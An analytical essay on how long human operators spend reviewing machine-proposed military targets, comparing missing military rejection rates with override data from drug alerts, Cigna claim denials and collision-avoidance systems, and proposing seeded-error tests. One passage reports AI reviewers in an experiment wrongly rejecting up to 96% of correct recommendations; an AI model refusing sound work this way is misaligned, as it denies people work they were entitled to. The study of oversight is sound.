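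In *Written Statement for the Record*, submitted to Congress, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says that analysts used to switch between eight disconnected screens. If the specialist had been using the 75 seconds he saved per target to find files and copy coordinates, he examined the target as closely as before. If he had been using them to form his own opinion of the image, the software replaced his scrutiny. The Army could find out by giving operators the same files on the same single screen with the software's labels hidden. If they still took about 45 seconds, the better layout would explain the saving, and if they went back to two minutes, the labels would explain it.

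The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which did much to develop Maven in the field, wanted to make 1,000 decisions an hour about targets, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The corps counted decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to choose one. The report credits a cell of about 20 people with doing work that had once taken some 2,000. If a cell of that size met the goal and divided the decisions evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. An officer could reach the goal by refusing every target, so it is better than a quota of strikes, but it still rewards haste.

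Ukraine's Avengers system searches video from drones and fixed cameras for Russian vehicles and weapons. The Ukrainian defence ministry has said that it identifies about 12,000 pieces of equipment a week, or 71 an hour. Commentators sometimes compare this with the Maven figure, but it counts identifications, which are boxes drawn around objects on a screen. Several cameras may find the same tank on the same day, and most identified vehicles are never attacked because they are out of range or not worth a drone. The ministry's figure does not show how many of the 12,000 a person looked at, or for how long.

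| Reported figure | Reviewers assumed | Average time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Gaza, first 100 hours: 36 targets an hour | 10 (Elliott's estimate) | 16.7 minutes |
| Gaza, first 100 hours: 36 targets an hour | 1 | 100 seconds |
| Maven: up to 80 approvals an hour | 1 | 45 seconds |
| The same specialist without Maven: 30 an hour | 1 | 2 minutes |
| 18th Airborne Corps goal: 1,000 decisions an hour | 20 | 72 seconds |
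| Avengers: 71 identifications an hour | 1 | 50 seconds |

Every time in the last column is a maximum, because it was calculated as if reviewers never paused. Only the two Maven rows describe someone known to have done the work alone. For Gaza and Avengers, the result depends almost entirely on the number of reviewers, which neither government has released.

### The 2026 campaign against Iran

The United States used Maven far more heavily in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026 and which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury. Stanley's statement of 14 May, the fullest official account, credits Maven and a companion data platform with helping US forces strike more than 13,000 targets "in just weeks" and with compressing targeting timelines "from days into seconds". If the strikes took six weeks, the pace was about 13 targets an hour, roughly a third of Israel's in the first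 100 hours over Gaza. At that pace, one person reading without a break would have had more than four and a half minutes for each file.

The phrase "from days into seconds" is more troubling than the number of targets. Stanley does not define the interval. If it runs from the first detection of a target to the order to attack, the human review within it also lasted seconds. If it covers only the software's work of gathering and sorting data, it doesn't limit the length of the review. Elsewhere in the same statement, he says that the time needed to synchronise targeting across the Middle East fell from weeks to hours, which would leave time for a serious review. To reassure Congress, he could have reported the software's processing time and the officer's review time separately.

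According to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that advanced AI tools cut processes that had taken hours or days to seconds, and that people would always make the final decision on whether and when to fire. Nothing public contradicts the second claim, but it would be true even if officers approved proposals in two seconds.

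In the first days of the war, Congress knew little more than the public. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, told reporters that he lacked the detail to know whether a person always approved strikes, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted classified briefings. Rob Wittman, another Republican on the committee, said that there was never a strike without a human in the loop. Wittman may well have been right, but Rogers's answer shows that Wittman's claim was not based on information the whole committee had seen.

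On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported, citing UN and Iranian officials, that more than 100 of them were under 12. The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Amnesty International found from satellite images that the school had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

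It is not publicly established that software proposed the school as a target, so Minab isn't evidence that someone failed to review a machine's proposal properly. But the site's history resembles the earlier example of the mislabelled water tank. If a target file still showed the building as part of the base, an officer could have read the file carefully and approved the target.

Lawmakers returned to the subject on 16 September at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), mentions concern about the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions. Witnesses told the commission that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions that AI shapes, according to *AI military targeting may move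 faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026), published that evening. The five listed witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a Ukrainian-led policy institute and a university ethics centre. None came from the Pentagon, so no witness could have provided operator logs.

### Somalia before and after Maven

One analysis, which used no internal military records, has tried to measure how targeting software affects civilians. Airwars, a British group that documents civilian casualties, compared alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after December 2017, when Maven's image-recognition software reached a base there. Shabibi (2026) published the results in *Maven's dawn* in November with the news site The Intercept. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's summary, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose,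 Airwars Data* (2026).

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but most of the increase corresponds to the greater number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to more strikes and 19 to more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 9 in 64 to more than 31 in 153. With so few strikes, that difference could easily be due to chance.

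Even a well-established increase would not show that Maven caused it. Shortly before the software arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which relaxed a rule requiring near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration also let commanders lower in the chain approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike. The Intercept calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across a large sample of strikes, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which ones used AI.

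The analysis does weaken the claim that the software protected civilians, at least in its early years. Advocates of such systems predict fewer civilian deaths per strike, but the Somali figures rose. According to Bot Mutiny, Manson's book *Project Maven* also reports that the first models detected objects correctly less than 30% of the time in new terrain and uncertain conditions, though not specifically in Somalia. It is unclear whether the software missed more than 70% of objects or more than 70% of its detections were false, and only false detections would have put wrong proposals in front of an operator.

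Airwars counted deaths, and without the strike files it can't determine how an operator reached a decision. A strike that kills two civilians may result from a mistaken identification that a glance at another image would have corrected, or from an hour's deliberation that ended with a commander accepting those deaths in order to kill a militant leader.

Shabibi also describes a strike in which Maven's role is clearer. During the 2019 raid in Syria that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. He told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm.

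The number of seconds the commander took is unknown, but it matters less here than the fact that people had missed the vehicle. The analysts had been watching the compound, so probably nobody had an earlier impression of the vehicle to compare with the machine's output. The commander could not ask what it was doing there without delaying an attack in the middle of a raid.

### Two shootdowns with known times

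Air defence is the one field in which investigators have published what crews saw and how long they had. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both of its crew. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the battery's computer had classified the returning aircraft as an enemy missile that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and believed they were the target. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

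This crew had a minute, three times as long as the Lavender officer took, but that was too short for them to overrule the computer. The system that identifies friendly aircraft had failed to identify the Tornado. Most of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not easily ask anyone else. Their training had also concentrated on recognising threats and neglected false alarms. An officer with a live video feed and a telephone could have checked the target far more thoroughly in the same time.

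The crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988, during a gunfight with Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf, they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 about seven minutes after it took off, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members told the captain that it was descending like an attacking fighter. The Navy's investigation concluded that stress and unconscious distortion of the data had probably played a major part.

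The crew of the *Vincennes* did not defer to a machine, and they had several times as long to decide as the Patriot crew. Aegis had not recommended an attack, so the log would contain no machine-proposed engagement, and therefore no rejection or decision time. Anyone who treats overrides as a sign of human judgement would have to count the crew's disregard of the correct data in their favour.

### The missing rejection rates

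No military is known to publish the share of machine-proposed engagements that its operators refuse. The statements from the IDF and the Pentagon don't include this figure, and neither do the accounts from people who used Lavender and Maven. The public evidence consists of decision times of 20 seconds from one officer and 45 seconds from one specialist, and Mimran's statement that operators refused some engagements.

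Armed forces have a legitimate reason to keep these rates secret. An enemy who knew that operators rejected 30% of proposals in one sector and 2% in another would learn something about where decoys were working. Publishing a yearly total for a whole theatre after a delay would reveal much less. Armed forces could also show legislators the detailed figures in private, and Rogers would then not have had to say that he did not know.

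Some militaries may not have a rejection rate to report. When journalists and campaigners asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that had killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the US department said it was impossible to determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*. A department that cannot tell which strikes began with a machine's proposal cannot count the proposals or calculate the share that operators rejected.

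## What override rates and review times meant in medicine, insurance and aviation

Hospitals, insurers and air traffic agencies have for years recorded override rates and review times, the kind of figures armies keep secret. In some of these fields, reviewers later checked whether the people who disagreed with the machine, or agreed with it within a second, were right.

### Doctors who override drug alerts

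When a doctor prescribes a drug by computer, the software may warn that the patient is allergic to it, that the dose is too high or that it reacts badly with another drug. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert, which means rejecting the software's advice. Doctors usually override these alerts. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies, in which the average override rate ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%.

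In many of these studies, pharmacists, doctors or nurses then used patients' records to judge whether a sample of the overrides was appropriate. They accepted an override if the doctor's reason agreed with published guidelines and the record supported it, for example by showing that the patient had already taken the drug without harm. The share they judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% across the studies. Reviewers within a study usually agreed, so most of that spread must come from differences between the studies in alerts, patients and criteria.

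One of the 23 studies, which covered outpatients between 2009 and 2011, reported results for each type of alert. The last column below assumes that the overrides the reviewers judged were typical.

| Reason for the alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 1,000 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 62 |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 686 |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% | 482 |
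| Interaction between two drugs | 60.2% | 12% | 530 |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 51 |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but they were nearly always right to override the allergy alerts and nearly always wrong to override the kidney alerts. A hospital that tracked only the override rate would have missed this difference.

Even the 92% does not show that doctors read the allergy alerts. If 92% of all allergy alerts were irrelevant, a doctor who dismissed every alert unread would also have been right 92% of the time. To tell these cases apart, reviewers must also examine the alerts that doctors did not override. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 alerts, of which doctors had overridden 200. Only 28 of the 382 (7.3%) were clinically relevant, so at least 154 of the 182 alerts that doctors did not override were irrelevant.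 The researchers chose 20 drugs because doctors often overrode their alerts, so alerts in general were probably relevant more often.

A very high override rate therefore often results from poor alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that software in two Saudi hospitals generated 323 alerts for every 100 drugs that doctors ordered for inpatients, and that staff overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts across both hospitals. Some alerts are faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that was meant for staff admitting patients to hospital but also appeared when an outpatient doctor opened the record.

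Poor alerts can also make doctors careless. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become a habit, so that doctors miss the alerts that matter. The prevalence effect, in which people miss more of what they rarely see, would also make them more likely to miss these alerts. An override rate of 95% may thus begin as a sensible response to bad software and continue because doctors override alerts without reading them.

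Doctors with the highest override rates may still be careful. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied 24,849 alerts about drug interactions at primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant warnings. Doctors and other prescribers still overrode 60%. The researchers took eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode most often and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. The other 158 were inappropriate and serious. In 45 of them the combination of drugs risked a sharp fall in blood pressure, and in 26 it risked damage to the heart. Of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, five examined whether inappropriate overrides harmed patients, and all five reported more harm.

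Evidence on alerts that use machine learning is thinner. *Beyond Human Error*, a review of medication safety in intensive care, describes models that use doctors' past responses to predict which warnings they will dismiss, so that a hospital can hide those warnings. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, and the review calls for trials to check that the filtered alerts are as safe as the full set. A model trained on past overrides of the kidney alerts in the table would learn to hide warnings that doctors should have heeded. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, tested machine-learning alerts prospectively but without a comparison group, so the study alone cannot show whether doctors respond better to them than to ordinary alerts.

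### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest insurers in the United States, reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each refused claim. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, and its partner The Capitol Forum based the figure on internal company documents. According to the documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 through a process called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Software compared each test or treatment with a list of the illnesses for which Cigna accepted it. If the patient's illness was not on the list, the software sent the claim to a doctor for refusal.

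In this process the software proposes refusing a claim, and a doctor who refuses it is accepting that proposal. The 300,000 refusals are therefore equivalent to operators approving proposed weapons engagements. Nobody has reported how often doctors rejected a refusal that the software proposed.

The 1.2 seconds is an average over batches. One former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to sign off 50 claims, or 0.2 seconds each. At the reported average, all 300,000 refusals took doctors about 100 hours. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in the two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at that rate.

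Cigna allowed much more time for deciding whether to authorise a treatment in advance. Its target in early 2022 was four minutes, according to a later ProPublica story reprinted by PNHP, an organisation of American doctors. Some Cigna doctors complained that they could not do a good job in that time. At four minutes each, the 300,000 claims would have taken 20,000 hours, the work of nearly 60 full-time doctors. PxDx dealt with tests that typically cost a few hundred dollars, and the former executive who developed it said that reviewing such claims one by one could cost more than paying them.

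Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors refused claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the right codes, and that patients had already received the care in question. Automatic approval of some claims does not explain what doctors did with the others. In its reply to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and the allegation about 1.2 seconds. It admitted using the process both to speed up payment and to determine whether some services were medically necessary.

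The best defence of the short review is that doctors had already decided which illnesses justify a test, so checking a claim against their list was clerical work. But a list cannot cover every patient. ProPublica followed one man whose doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on appeal because the man's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. The second doctor had checked more than the codes and still reached the wrong answer, so a longer review would not necessarily have helped.

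Few refusals received any such check. One Cigna document estimated that 5% of people would appeal. If Cigna had counted a refusal as mistaken only when an appeal succeeded, its measured error rate could not have exceeded about 5%, even if every refusal had been wrong.

Patients sued in July 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) repeated the 1.2-second figure as an allegation, which a court must accept as true at that stage. Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed for a reason that did not depend on review time. The patients said that their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director. According to Courthouse News, Drozd found that treating this promise as kept when a director merely "pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language. On that reasoning,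 the promise would also be broken if a director took a minute to press the button. Review time would be evidence that the director had not made a decision.

The order also shows the limits of an average review time. Three of the six named patients could not pursue the PxDx claims because Cigna produced evidence that the process had never handled their cases. Cigna sends a separate letter with every PxDx refusal, and there were no such letters for these three. Their refusals may still have been wrong, but the 1.2-second average did not apply to them.

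No court has yet tested the figure at trial in this case. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, the two sides reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed to keep arguing until March 2027 over whether the case can cover everyone affected. A parallel case is under way in Connecticut.

### Pilots who receive a command to climb or descend

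Airliners carry TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which tracks nearby aircraft. If it calculates a risk of collision, it issues a "resolution advisory", an order to climb, descend or level off. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains that the software assumes the pilot will respond after five seconds, and cites an estimate that the system cuts the risk of a mid-air collision about eightfold when one of the two aircraft carries it.

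These commands resemble proposals in air defence because the response is due within seconds and a computer can record it. The aircraft's movement shows what the pilot did, so investigators do not need to time a button press.

Pilots do not always comply with collision-avoidance commands, and the measured rate depends heavily on how investigators define compliance. According to SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey*, earlier estimates of the share of commands pilots did not follow ranged from 1% to 35%. A study of the Boston area, cited in *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011), found that pilots responded as the designers had assumed in only 13% of cases. In 64% they moved the right way but too slowly or too gently, and in 23% they moved the opposite way.

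*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 collision-avoidance commands in a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace. The study, done for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, used two methods to judge pilots' responses. The table gives the results eight seconds after the command.

| Response after eight seconds | Strict method | Method allowing for reaction time |
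|---|---|---|
| Followed the command | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak, or no response | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Too strong | 5% | 4% |

The strict method checks whether the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet a minute when TCAS orders the pilot to level off. A pilot who responds exactly as the designers assumed takes five seconds to react, then slows the climb by about 483 feet a minute every second. Eight seconds after the order, the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet a minute, and the strict method can count this as a response in the opposite direction. The other method measures the change in vertical speed, so it counts slowing in the pilot's favor. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that the strict method counts too many opposite responses.

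The researchers also could not tell exactly when a command had appeared, because the radar system updated every four seconds and the messages carried no time stamp. This uncertainty of up to four seconds is large compared with the five seconds a pilot has to respond.

Some of the non-compliance was real by either method. Pilots followed at most about a third of commands to climb or descend, and most who were responding weakly or not at all after eight seconds were still doing so after twelve. But the share of commands to level off that pilots followed, by the strict method, rose from about 43% at eight seconds to 63% at twelve, which suggests that many of those pilots were just late.

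Outcomes were a poor guide to whether pilots had responded correctly. When TCAS told climbing pilots to level off, those who did the opposite, by the strict method's classification, passed the other aircraft with an average vertical separation of 872 feet, against 615 feet for those who complied. The samples were tiny, with seven and six cases. A late response to this command often ends well because pilots usually get it as they approach an altitude where they already intend to level off, a safe 1,000 feet from the other aircraft. When TCAS told pilots to descend, those who complied averaged 407 feet of separation, and the two who did the opposite averaged 60.

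The study did not investigate why pilots failed to comply. SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Not Followed* says that one of the most common reasons is that the crew can see what they take to be the other aircraft. That cannot be the whole explanation, because above about 29,000 feet, where pilots are less likely to see the other aircraft, they correctly followed only 4 of 28 commands to climb.

Pilots must nevertheless obey TCAS unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020) traces this rule mainly to a collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, in 2002. One crew received a TCAS instruction to descend and the other an instruction to climb. The first crew obeyed, but the second followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, and the aircraft collided. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, the aircraft would have missed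 each other. Until then it had been unclear whether the controller or TCAS took precedence.

When two aircraft receive coordinated commands, a pilot who overrides one defeats the plan for both. In 84% of the European encounters only one aircraft received a command, so coordination is not the only reason to comply. Obeying an unnecessary command causes little more than a brief change of altitude, while ignoring a necessary one may kill everyone aboard both aircraft. A pilot who complies at once with every command is therefore doing the job well, although the same record from a targeting officer would look like rubber-stamping. The pilot's job is to carry out a decision that engineers examined in advance, and there is too little time to examine it again.

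Airbus offers one function that reduces the number of commands in crowded airspace and another that uses the autopilot to help crews follow the rest, but neither gives pilots more scope to disagree.

### What carries over to weapons

An army could copy the hospitals' method of judging overrides. It could report refusals separately for vehicles, buildings and people, as the outpatient study did for allergy and kidney alerts. It could also settle the definition of a response before calculating anything, because two reasonable definitions in the European radar study put compliance at 38% and 55%. The Cigna documents show why a log should record whether an officer signed proposals one at a time or in batches.

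The greatest difficulty in applying the civilian figures to strikes is that armies rarely learn afterwards whether the decision was right. Reviewers can go back to a patient's record, and radar shows how far apart two aircraft passed. After a strike, the evidence may be under rubble in territory the attacker does not control, and the people who knew who was in the building may be dead. Refusals are no easier to check, because an officer who spares a suspect may never learn whether that person was a fighter. When the truth is unavailable, testers have to use cases whose answers they already know, as airports do when they insert test images of weapons among the X-rays.

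An enemy may also shape what the operator sees by building decoys, hiding among civilians and studying which proposals operators approve, whereas drug interactions do not change to deceive a doctor. A catch rate measured in testing may therefore be wrong within months. Deception can also change how much people trust the machine. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* cites a simulator study in which pilots who thought an attacked TCAS was malfunctioning were likely to limit it to warnings without commands, or even to put it on standby. Operators of an air-defence system might likewise start refusing sound proposals after a week of false alarms, which an enemy could cause deliberately.

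Finally, nobody can undo a wrongly approved strike once the missile has hit, whereas mistakes in medicine, insurance and aviation can sometimes be corrected. "Will monitor" is among the most common reasons that doctors give for overriding an alert, and a doctor who sees a bad reaction can often stop the drug. Cigna eventually paid for the blood test. TCAS can revise a command while the aircraft are still converging, as it did 169 times in the European recordings.

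The rule requiring pilots to obey makes sense because an unnecessary climb is easy to reverse. Hesitation can also be fatal for a crew facing an incoming ballistic missile, but a mistaken launch may kill the crew of a friendly aircraft, as the Patriot battery's did in 2003. When the target is a building, an officer can reverse a refusal but not a strike, so the same reasoning favours refusing when in doubt.

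## Baselines that separate a reliable machine from an inattentive operator

An army that seldom learns the truth after a strike can still test its operators on proposals whose truth it knows beforehand. The equation for the rejection rate, R, shows what such tests have to supply. If q is the error share, h the catch rate and f the false-rejection rate, the equation can also take this form:

R = f + q·(h − f)

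The operator rejects a fraction f of correct proposals and a fraction h of wrong ones. A log contains only the overall rejection rate R, so investigators need a comparison that measures some of the other quantities or holds them steady while one changes.

### Planting known mistakes

A seeded error is a proposal that testers know to be wrong and put into the queue among the genuine ones, such as a photograph of a water tank labelled "rocket launcher". Testers also insert proposals they know to be sound, and operators don't know which proposals are tests. The share of seeded errors that operators refuse gives h, the share of sound tests they refuse gives f, and the genuine proposals give R. The formula given earlier then yields the error share:

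q = (R − f) / (h − f)

If R is 2.8% and f is 1%, the error share is 2% when the operator refuses 90 of 100 seeded errors (Case A) and 20% when the operator refuses only 10 (Case B).

Catching all 30 seeded errors shows, at 95% confidence, only that an operator misses fewer than about one mistake in ten. An operator who misses 9.5% of mistakes still has a 5% chance of catching 30 in a row, because 0.905^30 is about 0.05. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the general upper limit on the miss rate after k checks without a failure as 1 − 0.05^(1/k), which is roughly 3/k.

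| Seeded errors, all caught | Highest miss rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

This uncertainty carries over into the estimate of the error share, and it is greater for bad operators. If an operator catches 27 of 30 seeded errors, the true catch rate probably lies between 73% and 98%, and the error share between 1.9% and 2.5%. If the operator catches 3 of 30, the catch rate could be anywhere from 2% to 27%, so the error share is at least 7%, with no useful upper limit. A commander can still act on this estimate, because even at the favourable end the operator approves about 50 wrong attacks in every 1,000 proposals.

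The false-rejection rate, f, is harder to estimate. Two refusals in 200 sound test proposals are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 3.6%. If f were 3.6%, it would exceed the overall rejection rate of 2.8%, and the formula would return a negative error share. Testers can avoid this problem by having senior analysts re-examine every refusal of a genuine proposal, since 1,000 proposals yield only 28. If 18 of those refusals were right, operators correctly refused 1.8% of all proposals. Dividing by a catch rate of 90% then gives an error share of 2% without using f.

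Testers who plant only errors will overrate a reviewer who rejects too readily. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues on AI reviewers of restaurant recommendations, one model's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96% as the accounts of checking became more detailed. The five models together caught at least 99% of the flawed recommendations throughout, so they would have scored almost perfectly on a test containing only flawed ones.

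### Test images in airport screening

For more than twenty years, airports have tested screeners during live work with threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's real bag. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners over four years at a European airport, where the computer added a false threat to 2.9% of bags. A screener who suspected something pressed a button, and the screen showed at once whether the item was a test. If it was, the screener had to examine the bag again without the false threat; otherwise, staff inspected the bag.

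Screeners must take many tests before their scores can distinguish skill from luck. Buser and colleagues measured this as reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in skill. In the first half-year, 93 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum for a first indication. A reliability of 0.9, the ideal when someone's job depends on the score, required 357. By the last half-year, these requirements had risen to 189 and 728 tests, because the average score had passed 90%, which made screeners hard to tell apart. No screener saw 728 tests in that period. A targeting officer who handled 50 proposals a day, 2.9% of them tests, would need about two months to see 93 tests and eight months to see 357.

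The airport also sent people through with real prohibited items in their bags, and screeners caught the items in 79% of nearly 1,200 attempts. The odds of catching a real item rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on the test images. But screeners scored higher on the test images than on the real items, so the images were better for comparing screeners than for predicting how many real items they would find.

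Catch rates on test images can overstate how well screeners detect real threats, partly because some test images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to judge 600 test images from an airport where the average catch rate was 88%. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic, for instance because a weapon seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. If screeners at the airport caught all the unrealistic images, they caught only about 82% of the rest.

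The European airport could not measure false rejections because its system kept only total counts of the ordinary bags that screeners stopped. Many of those bags held a large bottle of liquid or a laptop the passenger should have taken out. An army would have the same problem if it counted all refusals together, since an officer may refuse a correctly identified target because a bus is passing.

Records can also be incomplete. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report on the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) by Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that nearly 14% of American airports had submitted no test-image results for 2013. The TSA had switched off the images on some new X-ray machines because the software was incompatible.

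### Experts who reviewed an AI's planted mistakes

Airport screeners look for threats without advice. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, planted errors in an AI's advice, which is closer to a machine-proposed engagement. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, from 1 to 5. They then saw the AI's score and reasons for each quality, recorded how far they agreed, and could revise their own score. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by two points or more. They warned participants that the AI could be wrong but did not say they had altered its scores.

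The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. A test built from large errors would therefore overstate how many small ones an operator catches.

These rates give a d′, the measure of discrimination used earlier, of about 1.1, close to that of the careless operator in Case B. An officer with the same rates who reviewed 1,000 proposals, 20 of them wrong, would stop about 9 wrong attacks and refuse 98 sound ones. An army also cannot use these rates in its own formula. With f at 10% and a rejection rate of 2.8%, the formula gives a negative error share, because officers who refuse 2.8% of all proposals cannot be refusing 10% of the sound ones.

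Experts revised their own scores in 21% of the cases with a planted error and 17% of the cases where the AI was right. Dong and colleagues conclude that people often notice a bad output without changing their rating. An expert whose first score was right had no reason to revise it, so this result reflects less badly on the experts than it appears to. A targeting officer who approves an attack despite private doubts is in a different position, so a military test should count refusals and ignore expressions of doubt.

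The planted errors also made up more than a fifth of the displayed scores. People catch a smaller share of mistakes when mistakes are rare, so 44% probably overstates the share an officer would catch if the software erred twice in a hundred.

### Objections to planting false targets

An operator who misses a seeded error in a weapon system has approved an attack. A hidden tag on the test is meant to stop the order from going further, but such tags can fail. In April 2006 a screener at Atlanta's main airport saw what looked like an explosive. *Glitch Caused Atlanta Airport Shutdown* (AviationPros) reports that she pressed the button that should have identified the image as a test, and it did not respond. Officials closed the checkpoints for two hours, which affected at least 120 flights. Schneier (2006), in *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation*, adds that staff had searched the bags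 on the conveyor belt for the nonexistent device. A similar failure in a targeting system could send a missile to a place that testers had chosen because nobody should attack it.

In a safer design, the weapon would accept only proposals on a separate list of genuine ones, so it would not fire on a test that had lost its tag. This could work in approval mode, although an army would have to test the list as thoroughly as it tests the weapon. It is much harder to justify in veto mode, where the system fires unless someone intervenes and a false radar track could distract a crew from a real missile. Those crews should encounter seeded errors in simulators, or on recorded data when they are off duty.

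Tests can also change how operators treat genuine proposals. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only in test images may assume a bag is safe once the screen shows that it contains no test. An officer might likewise mistake a strange but genuine proposal for a test. The airport's rule of looking again after a test reduces this risk, and occasional covert tests with real objects reduce it further.

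Simulators avoid these dangers but leave out fear, quotas and the consequences of refusing a superior's target. The airport results suggest that the ranking of operators carries over from an artificial test to a real one better than their absolute scores do. If officers catch 90% of mistakes in a simulator but only 60% in combat, the formula gives an error share of 2% when the true share is about 3%. An army can therefore treat this estimate as a minimum, provided that officers refuse sound proposals about as often in both settings.

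Operators may also learn to recognise tests. GAO reports that the TSA hired a contractor to run covert tests at 40 airports that local staff had been testing. Screeners performed worse on the contractor's tests, and officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. At 7 of the 10 airports GAO contacted, officials reported difficulty finding testers the screeners would not know. The gap later narrowed, which TSA officials attributed to better communication with the airports. An army would do well to have outsiders prepare its tests from the start.

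Preparation can make a test more realistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that testers can check a complete, pre-recorded image of a bag for flaws before anyone sees it, but only where the screener cannot see the actual bag. Most targeting officers cannot see the site in person, so testers could reuse whole files from past mistakes. They could also reuse correct files to measure the false-rejection rate, which the airport lacked. The method fails when the officer has live video of the site.

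No test with seeded mistakes covers a mistake that the file cannot reveal. Dong and colleagues altered 34 scores but discarded 8, because the experts had no clear consensus or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. That was fair to the experts, but an officer who caught every seeded mistake could still approve an attack on a school because an out-of-date file shows it as a barracks.

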